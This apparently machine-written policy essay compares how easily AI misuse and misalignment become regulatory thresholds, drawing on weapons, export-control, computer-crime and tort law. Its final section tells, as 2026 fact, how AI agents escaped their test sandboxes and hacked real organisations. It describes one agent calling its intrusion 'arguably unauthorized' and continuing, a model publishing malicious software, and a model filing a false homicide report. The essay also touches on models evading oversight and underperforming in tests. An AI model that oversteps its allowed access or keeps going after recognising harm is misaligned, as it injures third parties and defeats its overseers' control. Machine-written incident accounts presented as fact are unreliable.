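# Why misuse risks are easier than misalignment to turn into regulatory thresholds

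## What a regulatory threshold needs and what misuse and misalignment supply

A regulatory threshold is a stated condition that triggers a legal duty for anyone who meets it. In the European Union, for example, a chemical plant that stores more than a set tonnage of chlorine must submit a safety report to the authorities. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have tried to set similar thresholds for the most capable AI models. Much of that work concerns misuse, and rather less concerns misalignment. The reasons may lie in measurement, politics or both.

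Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a would-be terrorist might ask a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, or a criminal might have it write malicious code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the lab handles severe risks, defines misuse to include the use of stolen models as well as released ones.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. It can be minor, as when a user wants a bug fixed and a coding assistant deletes the failing test instead. In the extreme case, misalignment could lead to loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe the worry as models that might interfere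 with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Most misaligned behaviour never gets that far because someone notices and corrects it.

Legibility is how easily a regulator can name, measure and prove a risk with the categories and tests it already has. It is separate from the size of the risk, so a grave danger can still be illegible.

### Six components

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) advises lawmakers to identify a harm precisely and to find the actor best placed to prevent it. A threshold needs a named harm and a responsible party. It also needs an observable indicator, a cut-off on that indicator, a rule for what evidence proves that a case is above the cut-off, and a consequence for exceeding it.

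A drink-driving limit has all six. In England and Wales, the harm is death and injury on the road, and the responsible party is the driver. The indicator is alcohol in the body, with a cut-off at 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood or 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath. For evidence, police take two breath samples on an approved machine and must use the lower reading. The consequence is a conviction and, normally, a driving ban of at least a year. Prosecutors don't have to show that the driver drove badly. Before the Road Safety Act of 1967, British prosecutors had to show that drink had impaired the person's ability to drive, which defendants could dispute. The cut-off is only a rough measure of impairment, since some people drive tolerably at 90 milligrams and others dangerously at 60. Lawmakers accept the error because crash records tie the indicator to the harm closely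 enough, and because a machine can measure it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) use a shorter scheme for AI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They look for an if-then pair: if a measure of risk reaches a stated level, a measure of the developer's safeguards must reach its own stated level. They want the pair to be based on a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that the developer will accept. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the two levels are set correctly.

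### Two thresholds from one company

Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they assess severe risks and what they will do when those risks rise. Frameworks are not laws, but laws have begun to rely on them. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Google DeepMind's framework is a useful test case because one company wrote thresholds for misuse and misalignment in the same format, so differences between regulators or legal systems cannot explain a gap between the two sets.

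Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) when, in Google's reference scenarios, it gives uplift to attackers who have only low to medium resources, and the extra harm to be expected is "at severe scale". Uplift is the extra success or harm an actor achieves with an AI system, compared with a baseline without it. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI.

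The misalignment counterpart, "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", comes from the previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Instrumental reasoning here means working out steps towards a goal, including deceptive ones. A model reaches this level when it can work out and use details of the setting it runs in (situational awareness) and get round basic oversight (stealth) well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

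On 17 April 2026 Google published version 3.1, the current version of its framework, which keeps the CBRN wording but drops the instrumental reasoning levels. The text of Level 1 remains almost word for word under a new name, "Stealth and Situational Awareness", in a new lower tier called "tracked capability levels". Google reserves this tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Component | CBRN uplift level 1 (April 2026) | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (September 2025) | Stealth and Situational Awareness level (April 2026) |
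|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Filled: harm from a CBRN attack | Partly: loss of human control, with no resulting injury named | Partly: same wording |
| Responsible party | Filled: Google, against attackers of low to medium resources | Filled: Google | Filled: Google |
| Indicator | Filled: uplift in reference scenarios | Partly: two abilities that stand in for conduct | Partly: the same two abilities |
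| Cut-off | Partly: "severe scale", no number | Partly: "enough" ability that Google cannot rule the harm out | Partly: same wording |
| Rule of evidence | Partly: early-warning tests and expert judgement | Empty: misalignment left off the list of assessed domains | Partly: early-warning tests and periodic risk assessments |
| Consequence | Filled: recommended security level, safety case, review before external release | Nearly empty: monitoring that Google "may" apply | Partly: review before external release and high-risk internal use, no safety case |

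(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

The right-hand columns show that part of the gap came from drafting. In 2025 Google called its whole misalignment section illustrative, recommended no security level and attached no criteria for accepting the risk. Seven months later it had committed itself to periodic assessments of any model that reaches the level and had set conditions for deployment. These changes required no scientific discovery. A company or legislature can simply decide who is responsible and what the consequence is, and can partly settle the rule of evidence the same way. On the harder part of the problem, however, Google's framework became less specific. Version 3.1 dropped the 2025 version's Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models whose danger Google could not detect or rule out even while monitoring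 their outputs, and for which the table had listed "future work" in place of a safeguard.

The cut-off is weak for both misuse and misalignment. Google uses the word "severe" rather than a number, which is typical of the industry. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies and scored every one below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Google could not easily supply a number for CBRN either. In its safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its own estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data were lacking. The CBRN level rests on literature, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of Google's staff, whereas the drink-driving limit rests on data from thousands of crashes.

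The rule of evidence also has the same weakness for both risks. Google tests its own models and decides what the results mean, whereas police run a driver's breath test. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, makes this criticism of the whole document. Google can also avoid the consequences in much the same ways for both risks. It may judge its security adequate because it matches that of comparable models from other firms, or may decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) outweigh the risks.

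Unlike the misalignment level, the CBRN level has an indicator close to the harm. Testers can give people a task from a reference scenario, some with the model and some without, and compare how far they get. Testers can also probe for stealth and situational awareness, but a model that could evade its overseers may never try. Whether it would try depends on its disposition, which is harder to test than its capabilities. Under the acceptance rules in the current text, Google may deploy a model that has reached the misalignment level if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that serious harm would require. The threshold is therefore based on capabilities, but one of the grounds for deploying a model that has reached it is based on propensities.

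The duty also begins at different points for misuse and misalignment. Google requires deployment safeguards for CBRN only before external release. For misalignment, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems, because a misaligned model can do damage before any customer uses it. Product regulators mostly deal with goods on their way to market, and a misalignment duty would start before that stage.

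By October 2026, Google had a model near both its misuse and misalignment thresholds. Zvi's newsletter review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's finding that it "cannot rule out" the unmitigated model approaching CBRN uplift level 1, for biological information, or the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. As written, only the misalignment threshold depends on what Google cannot rule out, while the CBRN threshold requires a positive finding that the model provides uplift. In practice, Google reported on both in the same terms and added safeguards. Zvi sees a trend across the large laboratories towards "holistic" assessment, in which they run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole. He says this works only where the safety culture is strong. The two risks also overlap because a misaligned model could make misuse tests unreliable. The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's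 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has its own section on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) and deliberate underperformance.

Misuse is therefore easier to turn into a threshold, but by less than the contrast with a breath test would suggest. The CBRN level specifies the harm, the attackers and a comparison that testers can run, but it has no numerical cutoff.

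### Recklessness

Some people reject the division itself, at least in its older form of misuse versus accident. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post from early 2023 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), argues that neither word fits reckless development. A developer who rushes out a system despite known dangers does not want a catastrophe, so "misuse" is wrong, but "accident" excuses people who should have known better and in some cases did. On this view, most of the danger is "structural", like climate change, because competition rewards firms for cutting corners even if nobody intends harm.

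Several commenters defended the division because they wanted to keep the distinction between disasters that the people running the system intended and those they did not. In their view, "accident" had never meant that no one was to blame. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor failure in Pennsylvania, had the word in its title and assigned a good deal of blame.

The commenters seem to be right about vocabulary, provided that "misuse" and "misalignment" describe where the harm comes from and leave open whose fault it is. The objection has more force for thresholds. Google's CBRN level and its misalignment level both put the duty on the developer. Neither puts a duty on the terrorist, and no rule could put one on the model. A firm that releases, without safeguards, a model able to help with a nerve agent intends no harm, but it is the kind of firm a CBRN threshold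 is for. Both thresholds are therefore aimed at carelessness by developers. Criminal law's long experience with terrorists helps less than one might expect, because it identifies the harm and the attacker, but the duty has to fall on the developer.

The structural part of the objection is harder to answer, because no single party is responsible for a race between firms. Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A threshold that binds one developer at a time does not solve that problem, whether the risk is misuse or misalignment.

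### Two claims

The case for legibility consists of two claims, and the first can be true even if the second is false. The first is that misuse is easier than misalignment to write into a regulatory threshold. The second is that this difference explains AI policy's greater focus on misuse better than deliberate framing does. Deliberate framing would mean that advocates or companies chose to talk about bioweapons and hackers because they expected a more receptive audience.

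The claim about drafting holds only if the gaps on the misalignment side are hard to fix and not just the result of neglect. Google's revision shows that neglect explains some of them, though the distance between indicator and harm remained. The advantage must also apply to misuse in general, and Google's framework gives mixed evidence for that. Its third misuse domain, harmful manipulation, involves a malicious user like the others, yet Google still labels that threshold "exploratory" and describes the research as nascent. Meanwhile, one of the document's clearest criteria is in the chapter on misalignment and AI research. It describes a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A malicious user is not enough to make a risk easy to define, so the claim is safest for weapons and cyberattacks.

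The law could still address misalignment, even if misalignment is harder than misuse to turn into a threshold. Algorithmic bias is a useful parallel because it, too, is mostly unintended. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another. The lack of an agreed metric prevented a numerical threshold, but Colorado still enacted a statute in 2024 that called on developers to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination.

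The causal claim, that AI rules focus more on misuse than on misalignment because misuse is easier to measure, requires more evidence. The rules must in fact have this focus, and it must closely match what can be measured, so that the rules include measurable capabilities linked to loss of control and leave out kinds of misuse that are hard to measure. The people who drafted the rules must also have run into the measurement problem and acted on it. If framing caused the focus instead, it should appear even where a usable test for misalignment existed, and it should follow what advocates chose to stress.

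The two explanations, a missing test for misalignment and a deliberate choice of message, are hard to distinguish because an advocate may pick bioweapons precisely because officials already have a category for them. A third possible explanation is that loss of control sounds too implausible for people to take in. One commenter on the *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* post complained that newcomers keep assuming he means villains with AI, even after he has told them 25 times that he means AI nobody can control, because the latter sounds to them like science fiction. If a legislator removed loss of control from a bill, that would support the legibility explanation only if he did so because it couldn't be measured. Even if no measure existed, his reason might have been that the risk sounded absurd.

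## Weapons, export and computer-crime law as hooks for misuse rules

A legal hook is an existing legal category or power to which legislators or officials can attach a new rule. Many exist for misuse. Governments banned biological weapons, licensed the export of dangerous technology and criminalised hacking decades before chatbots became a concern. Anyone drafting an AI rule on pathogens or malware can borrow definitions, agencies and penalties from those laws. But the old laws mostly apply to the attacker, and they are much more useful for some parts of a threshold than for others.

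### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 187 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, without listing specific germs, so a flask of anthrax can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. This wording covers techniques that didn't exist in 1972, but it makes legality depend on purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. The convention has no inspectors, though a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council.

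The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, and Article IV leaves each state to control the people and companies on its territory. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone, but its ban on *assistance* mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations, not individuals such as a lone terrorist.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) closed most of that gap. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which let it set binding rules, according to a Chatham House briefing. Every state must outlaw the manufacture, acquisition or use of biological weapons by any "non-State actor", meaning anyone who acts without a state's lawful authority. It must also outlaw assisting or financing such a person, and control exports of related equipment and technology. A government that required AI developers to guard against helping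 bioterrorists could reasonably say it was carrying out Resolution 1540. That would stretch the text a little, because the resolution lists "assist" alongside acting as an accomplice, which suggests deliberate help.

Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code turns the convention into criminal law. Anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalty, so police can act before anyone has produced an agent. A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers possession of an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Section 175 also punishes anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization". This again leaves out help given to a lone attacker, although prosecutors could charge the helper under the general federal law on aiding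 and abetting.

The select-agent rules rely on a list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed germ or toxin without a certificate, unless an exemption applies. The Department of Health and Human Services issues the certificate after the Attorney General has done a security risk assessment of the applicant. Each certificate covers specific agents and activities at one location, for at most three years. The standard behind the list is no more exact than Google's "severe", since the Code's *Purpose and scope* refers to agents with the potential to pose "a severe threat". But a laboratory doesn't have to interpret that phrase, because it can check whether its sample is on the list.

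These rules also come closest to fitting an AI developer's situation. The U.S. Code provides up to five years in prison for transferring a select agent to someone the supplier knows, "or has reasonable cause to believe", is unregistered. The provision therefore covers careless suppliers as well as accomplices, and a company that releases a model without safeguards looks much more like a careless supplier.

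### Export controls

Export law starts from control lists, which describe items in technical terms. The Australia Group, an informal group of about forty governments, keeps a common list for chemical and biological weapons that covers fermenters with a capacity of 20 litres or more. An exporter can check the capacity on the specification sheet. Lists can also cover technology, such as the information required to produce a listed pathogen. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the United States.

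A list covers only what its drafters thought of, so governments add "catch-all" controls based on end use. A US exporter needs a licence for any item under the regulations, however ordinary, if it knows that the buyer will use the item to make biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and officials can infer it if the exporter deliberately avoided finding out. A related rule bars Americans from providing services that they know may assist a biological weapons programme abroad. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, can also impose civil fines without proving that the exporter knew anything was wrong.

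In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added AI models to the export control list. Its "AI Diffusion" rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with the most computation, with easier terms for companies from allied countries. BIS justified the control partly by the risk of misuse, including help to non-experts with weapons of mass destruction. But the threshold was the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and nobody had to show that a given model could help anyone build a weapon. The rule did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best open ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so the threshold had little effect.

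The next attempt used a letter to one company, Anthropic. Its most advanced model in June 2026 was Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra guardrails for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reported that Amazon had told the government about an apparent way around those guardrails. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, according to a letter described in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026),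 Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for releases and report malicious activity.

This was a very fast response to a suspected misuse risk, and it needed no new statute. But Commerce published no threshold of hacking ability above which a model needs a licence, so other developers could not tell whether they would be next. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) suggests that BIS could work out the relevant technical parameters and publish them in a temporary category of the control list. That would create a threshold, but someone would first have to decide what to measure.

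Commerce may also have exceeded its powers. Export law deals with transfers, but Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States and customers around the world use the models through the cloud. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

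The order rested on two powers, one better suited to misalignment than the other. The first covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, so it requires a hostile user. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, even without a hostile user. A government could try to apply this second power to a model that nobody can control, but restricting foreign customers would do little about a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own offices.

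### Computer crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. The Act also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending code, trafficking in passwords, breaking into a computer as part of a fraud, and extorting money by threatening damage. Maximum prison terms range from one year for simple unauthorised access to life for deliberate damage that recklessly causes a death. Some of the heavier penalties depend on numerical thresholds, such as losses of $5,000 within a year or damage to ten computers.

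The UK Computer Misuse Act of 1990 similarly sets maximum prison sentences that rise with the seriousness of the offence. The maximum is two years for unauthorised access, five for access with intent to commit a further serious offence, and ten for impairing a computer's operation. Causing or risking serious damage to the economy or the environment carries up to 14 years, and the maximum is life if the danger is to human life or national security.

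Both Acts clearly prohibit cyberattacks but barely cover the company whose model wrote the attacker's code. The American Act lets victims sue a hacker but expressly rules out suits under it for negligent software design. The British Act comes closer to covering suppliers. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an "article", which includes a program, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Taken literally, this might worry any developer whose own tests show that customers will try to use its model that way. However, guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether the article has a wide legitimate market, as a general-purpose chatbot obviously does. These offences also depend on a person's state of mind, which makes them harder to apply when no human directs an intrusion.

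### One attacker and several laws

Suppose a man in Ohio, working alone, asks a commercial chatbot for help growing a pathogen on the select-agent list. The chatbot identifies why his earlier attempts failed and gives him usable advice.

| Law | Harm | Forbidden actor | Agency | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention and Resolution 1540 | Biological weapons in anyone's hands | States directly, individuals through national law | Security Council | None for individuals |
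| Section 175 | Developing or holding an agent as a weapon | The man in Ohio and any knowing accomplice | FBI and federal prosecutors | Life in prison |
| Select-agent rules | Unregistered possession or transfer | The man and whoever supplied the agent | Health and agriculture departments, with the Attorney General | Usually five years, ten for people barred from holding such agents |
| Export regulations | Unlicensed transfer of listed technology | The exporter, possibly the developer, but only if the man is foreign or abroad | BIS | 20 years and $1 million; civil fines without proof of knowledge |
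| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Theft of information | The man, but only if he stole the model or broke into an account | FBI and Secret Service | Typically five years for valuable information |

The man is in serious trouble, and a prosecutor could convict him without mentioning AI. The developer probably isn't, because it answers millions of questions and doesn't know about him, so it has not *knowingly* assisted anyone. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the developer's monitoring had flagged him and it had kept answering. This gives a company that relies on its ignorance a reason not to monitor its users, and the export rules guard against that by treating wilful blindness as knowledge.

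An AI rule can therefore take its definition of the harm from section 175, its list of agents from the health department and an experienced agency from either. But it would have to create the developer's duty itself and set a cut-off for "usable help". None of these laws contains such a cut-off, and advice has no unit equivalent to the litres that measure a fermenter's capacity.

### Knowledge that is already public

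Weapons law has placed few restrictions on information. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, observe that export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention focus on chemicals and their precursors and do much less to restrict information on how to make a poison. Information is lightly controlled partly because biology is mostly used for good and partly because anyone can copy a paper. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful purposes. US export rules generally exclude material that is already public, which is where a language model learns much of its biology.

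One reply is that published facts differ from usable help. The man in Ohio could have found the papers himself, but no paper examined his failed culture, and an answer written for one customer is not published in any ordinary sense. This seems right, but it shifts the question from what the answer contains to how much it helped, which export officials have never had to measure. A licensing officer checks whether a document contains listed technology. Finding out whether the reader could have managed without it would take an experiment.

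The American constitution is a further obstacle. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth could chill parody and satire. Weapons instructions are a better target for regulation than satire, but the case law still makes them awkward to regulate. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is still disputed whether the same protection covers a model's weights or answers.

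Defenders of regulation can point out that free-speech protection does not cover intentionally helping a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Since 1999, federal law has also made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends, or knows that the pupil intends, a violent crime. Both precedents depend on intent or knowledge. The publisher in *Rice* had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help murderers, and an AI company is unlikely to concede that. A rule that required testing and safeguards without regulating particular answers would stand a better chance in court, but it would rely less on these precedents.

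### Open weights

Resolution 1540 and the select-agent rules both rely on somebody who controls the dangerous thing and can refuse to hand it over. A developer has that control while it keeps a model on its servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model themselves and remove its safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, removing them took deleting a few lines of code, according to Anderljung and Hazell. The January 2025 rule avoided this problem by exempting open weights altogether, which left out the models whose safeguards an attacker could most easily remove.

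Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the Anthropic order with the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when Washington restricted exports of strong encryption. That policy failed once good encryption was freely available worldwide, because it then hurt American companies without protecting anyone. The article points to two differences, that the leading models run on their owners' servers and that most attackers lack a data centre in which to run a stolen one. It expects both advantages to erode as open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen improve and run on cheaper hardware, and states have always had the hardware. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the quick reversal in June showed how hard it is to restrict one company while others offer similar capabilities. That may overstate the difficulty, since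 the government got commitments from Anthropic before it reversed the order.

Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, argues that a government can more or less monitor a state's access to certain chemicals but cannot monitor every possible attacker. He wants Congress to write controls for the new capabilities, including supervised access to biological design tools. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, also favours regulating particular capabilities and access to them, perhaps with customer checks like those that banks perform. He is sceptical of a rival proposal in which licensed outside verifiers would certify the AI systems of companies that opt in. The verifiers would need precise legal categories, and the existing ones do not match what the technology can do. Both Frazier's and Stout's proposals work best while users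 get access to models through a fairly small number of companies.

Even when there is no company to regulate, governments can still regulate access to pathogens. The man in Ohio needs the pathogen whichever model he used, and the registration rules apply to both him and his supplier. A hacker with open weights and a rented server doesn't need to buy any comparable material, so once the weights are public, computer-crime law can do little except punish him afterwards.

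## What the law does when an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended

Computer-crime law is written for hackers who know they are breaking in. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into several organisations' computers during testing by their developers, and no employee had chosen those targets. The agents were misaligned in the sense that they did things their developers had not intended. The victims had ordinary legal grievances, so lawyers can now discuss the problem using real incidents.

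### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on very hard problems found a way online and went looking for answers. From 11 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but their written reasoning often raised the possibility that the grader would check how they had got it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. During the attack one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California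 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment. One model, Opus 4.7, reached a database of real company data and continued after recognising in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped after working out that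 its target was real. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Google has admitted that its Gemini model hacked three companies, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. California alleges that in June OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

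Companies and officials disagree about how to classify these incidents. OpenAI calls its agents' conduct misaligned. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure because it had misinformed its models. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said the logs showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. OpenAI and Ferguson may both be right, because OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking problem but never told them to attack Hugging Face. A regulatory threshold for misalignment would have to specify which of these incidents count. A court hearing a claim for damages can often avoid that question and examine what the company did.

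### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it requires that someone "intentionally accesses" the computer, and a company can have that intention only through its people. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. The agent remarked that the intrusion was arguably unauthorised. A prosecutor would show a jury that remark if an employee had emailed it to a colleague, but coming from the agent it does not prove anything about any employee's state of mind.

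A prosecutor could try to show wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that this requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. An OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the company maintains that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what was happening. If so, this looks more like bad communication than deliberate ignorance. Recklessness doesn't help the prosecutor much either, because the Act's offence of reckless damage requires intentional unauthorised access first.

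The first major appeals ruling on agents and the Act came on 4 August 2026. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, and in March a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, in an opinion by Judge Smith (2026). The court reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person using the tool, and Perplexity's servers sent it instructions but never connected to Amazon's. Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary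 shoppers into accomplices.

The ruling is of little help to Hugging Face. A customer had asked Perplexity's assistant to visit Amazon, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was its user, which could make access easier to prove than it was for Amazon. Intent would still be missing, and the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide that question. Smith limited the ruling to the word "access" on the facts before the court, and left open both tort claims and cases where a developer has more control over the agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses how narrow it is. In comments under the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will now examine exactly what each provider does for its users, and that at some undefined point the provider will become the responsible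 party.

In Common Dreams, Les Leopold calls the intent requirement a potential loophole and wants a federal prosecution to test it. Arizona may provide a state-level test. On 18 November its attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She had not charged anyone.

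### Negligence and AB 316

Negligence does not require intent. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on an October discussion in Washington where lawyers and technologists went through its elements: a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm), a failure to take those precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

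OpenAI is in a weak position on foreseeability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Anthropic had less warning, but it acknowledges that measures such as checking internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs live might have prevented the break-ins. The next developer will find it harder to claim that such harm was unforeseeable, because the two disclosures came nine days apart and, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts it, the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

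Proving that a company fell below a reasonable standard is harder when nobody has agreed on the standard. OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. That might persuade a jury that the problem is difficult, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios. The judge reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise find that AI labs were too slow to adopt isolated test environments, but it would be ruling after the break-in and on one company's tests.

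Proving the right kind of injury is the less obvious obstacle. Courts readily compensate people for broken bones and damaged property but are wary of claims for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover purely economic losses by suing for negligence. A hacked company's main losses may be staff time and lost business, so its lawyers would have to argue that intrusion into its servers is a different kind of injury.

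California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame the victim in part, perhaps for the weak passwords that Anthropic's models exploited. OpenAI therefore couldn't defend a damages claim by arguing that its agents acted by themselves, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted what they would do. A jury may find those two arguments hard to tell apart. The statute also doesn't make up for a lack of intent in a criminal case.

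### Product liability and abnormally dangerous activities

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Claimants must show that what harmed them is a product, that it had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. California has let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since 1969, so an article on the legal site Mondaq is too quick to rule out product liability for the July victims because they had not bought or used anything. A better objection is that product law covers goods that a manufacturer puts on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the harm at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, but only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging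 Face's position could not.

The Mondaq article prefers strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the doctrine that makes a company pay for damage from blasting however careful it was. It applies the six factors in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law:

- the risk of harm is high
- the harm is likely to be great
- reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
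- the activity is not in common use
- the activity is unsuited to the place
- its dangers outweigh its value to the community

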